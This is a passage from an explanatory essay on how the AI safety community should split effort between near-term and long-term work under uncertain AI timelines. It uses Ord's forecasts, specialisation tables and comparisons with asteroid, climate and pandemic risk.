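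Ord and Dickens could both be right about different parts of the field. Researchers who test current models may plan mostly for early dates, while those who study AI's long-term effects assume they have decades. The field would then look balanced on average, even though neither group had planned for the other's timeline.

A LessWrong reader of the essay objected that Ord's range was far too wide. By the reader's calculation, the AI Futures Project's forecasts at the time put the chance of AI outperforming top experts within ten years at between 50% and 73%, so a 20-year project was unlikely to matter. That is correct, but most of the projects Ord defends take five to ten years. Another reader pointed out that Ord's median was only two or three years later than that of Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. The gap has grown since, because Lifland now expects much faster progress.

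Other commenters questioned whether transformative AI has a single date. Ord's examples of dramatic change also include AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, which might come years before or after AI that could take over. One commenter thought the ability to take over could plausibly come years after the other changes. Another replied that AI able to do so many jobs would also speed up AI research enormously, so the delay would be short. If the dates differ, each kind of work needs its own p, because a plan for mass unemployment could be due well before or after a solution to alignment.

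### What one person should do

If a community should spend 30% of its effort on present dangers, its members don't each need to spend 30% of their time on them. Suppose one researcher can do three units of urgent testing in a year or one unit of institution building, and a colleague has the opposite strengths. If both divide their time equally, together they do two units of each. If both specialise, they do three of each. Ord told Wiblin that the community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible period, but that each individual doesn't need to prepare for all of them.

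How a person should specialise depends on her own multiplier, meaning how much more valuable her work would be after a few years of preparation. An experienced researcher at the height of her abilities may have a multiplier close to 1, while a first-year student's could be 10. It also depends on what everyone else is doing. If p is 20% and the community's average multiplier is 3, a person should prepare for later only if her own multiplier is above these levels:

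| Share of the community's effort used now | Multiplier above which a person should prepare |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 30% | 3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 100% | 1.25 |

With the same forecast, a student with a multiplier of 5 should leave university for urgent work if the community uses only 10% of its effort now, but should keep studying if it uses 30% or more. One reader of Ord's essay found it heartening for people who are too young or have too few resources to contribute soon. The reader wrote that a college student could throw away a career for a desperate attempt, but would get only one chance to do it.

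To use the table, people need to know how the community divides its effort, and they don't. If a thousand people read that long-term work is neglected and all switch to it, they may create a shortage of short-term work. Funders and career advisers can reduce this problem because they see many people's plans and can steer the next few applicants toward whatever is missing. They could also publish rough counts of how many people are preparing for each date, which would help settle the disagreement between Ord and his critics.

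Which period to focus on also depends on the kind of work. Forethought considers some work more valuable if AI comes in 2035 or 2045, including outreach to school and college students, support for candidates for junior political offices, and building a safety field in China. It considers detailed plans that use existing techniques most valuable if AI comes by 2027. Taylor and MacAskill also tentatively advise people who want to improve a future without an AI takeover to focus on scenarios where AI arrives around 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives that late. Greenblatt calls this the most persuasive objection to his own view, although he doesn't currently accept it.

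Fear of regret is a poor guide to these choices. Someone who spends four years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete will feel foolish, but Ord points out that the decision may still have been the best one given what they knew at the time. The same is true of someone who drops a degree to prepare for a danger that doesn't come for 20 years.

### Risks with other patterns over time

The two-period model also works for other risks if p is the share of the total risk that falls before the later effort is ready. The overall size of a risk affects how large its budget should be but not how to divide that budget over time. In this table, later effort is ready in ten years and is three times as useful. The patterns are assumptions, apart from the use of Ord's forecast for AI:

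| Risk | Pattern over the next century | Share of risk in the first ten years | Best share of effort now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | The same every year | 10% | 15% |
| Climate change | Mostly in later decades | 2% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemics | The same every year for 30 years, then very low | 33% | 50% |
| AI, on Ord's forecast | One critical transition on an unknown date | About 45% | About two-thirds |

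AI's share is higher here than the earlier 30% because the later effort takes ten years to prepare instead of five, so the danger is more likely to arrive before that effort is ready.

The risk from asteroids is constant, so it is easy to calculate how much protection is lost by waiting. A defence built today protects people for the whole century, and one built in ten years protects them for 90% of it. Waiting is therefore better if the later defence would be at least 11% more effective. Searching the sky should still come early, because finding a dangerous asteroid decades ahead leaves time to build a defence against that particular one.

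The 3% for climate change is misleading for some kinds of work. The EA Forum overview notes that the large effects may come late, but much of what causes them happens early. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and a power station built this year may burn coal for 40 years. People can build most sea walls later, but they need to cut emissions before the damage appears. For emissions, p should be the share of the risk that becomes unavoidable in the next ten years, whenever the harm occurs.

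Engineered pandemics are a danger for as long as people can make the pathogens and lack good defences against them. If the yearly risk is 0.1% for 30 years, defences that halve it prevent about 1.5 percentage points of risk if they are ready now, but one point if they are ready in ten years. The length of the dangerous period may depend on AI. Forethought suggests that early AI could make engineered pandemics more likely each year until far more capable AI helps prevent them. Taylor estimated the chance that a catastrophe other than an AI takeover, mainly from war or engineered pathogens, happens in roughly the next century. He put it at 3% if AI research is automated by 2027 and 5% if it is automated by 2045. MacAskill's figures were 1.5% and 4.5%. These are guesses, but they imply that people who expect AI to arrive late should put more effort into preventing pandemics.

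A technology with one critical transition is different because a defence finished a month beforehand protects people as well as one finished ten years beforehand. The work only has to be finished before the transition, so p should be the chance that the danger arrives before the later work is complete, which may be years after that work begins. A community that spends ten years preparing and then four doing the research would finish in 2040. Under Ord's forecast, AI has a slightly better than even chance of arriving before then, which would raise the best share of effort for the present from about two-thirds to just over three-quarters.
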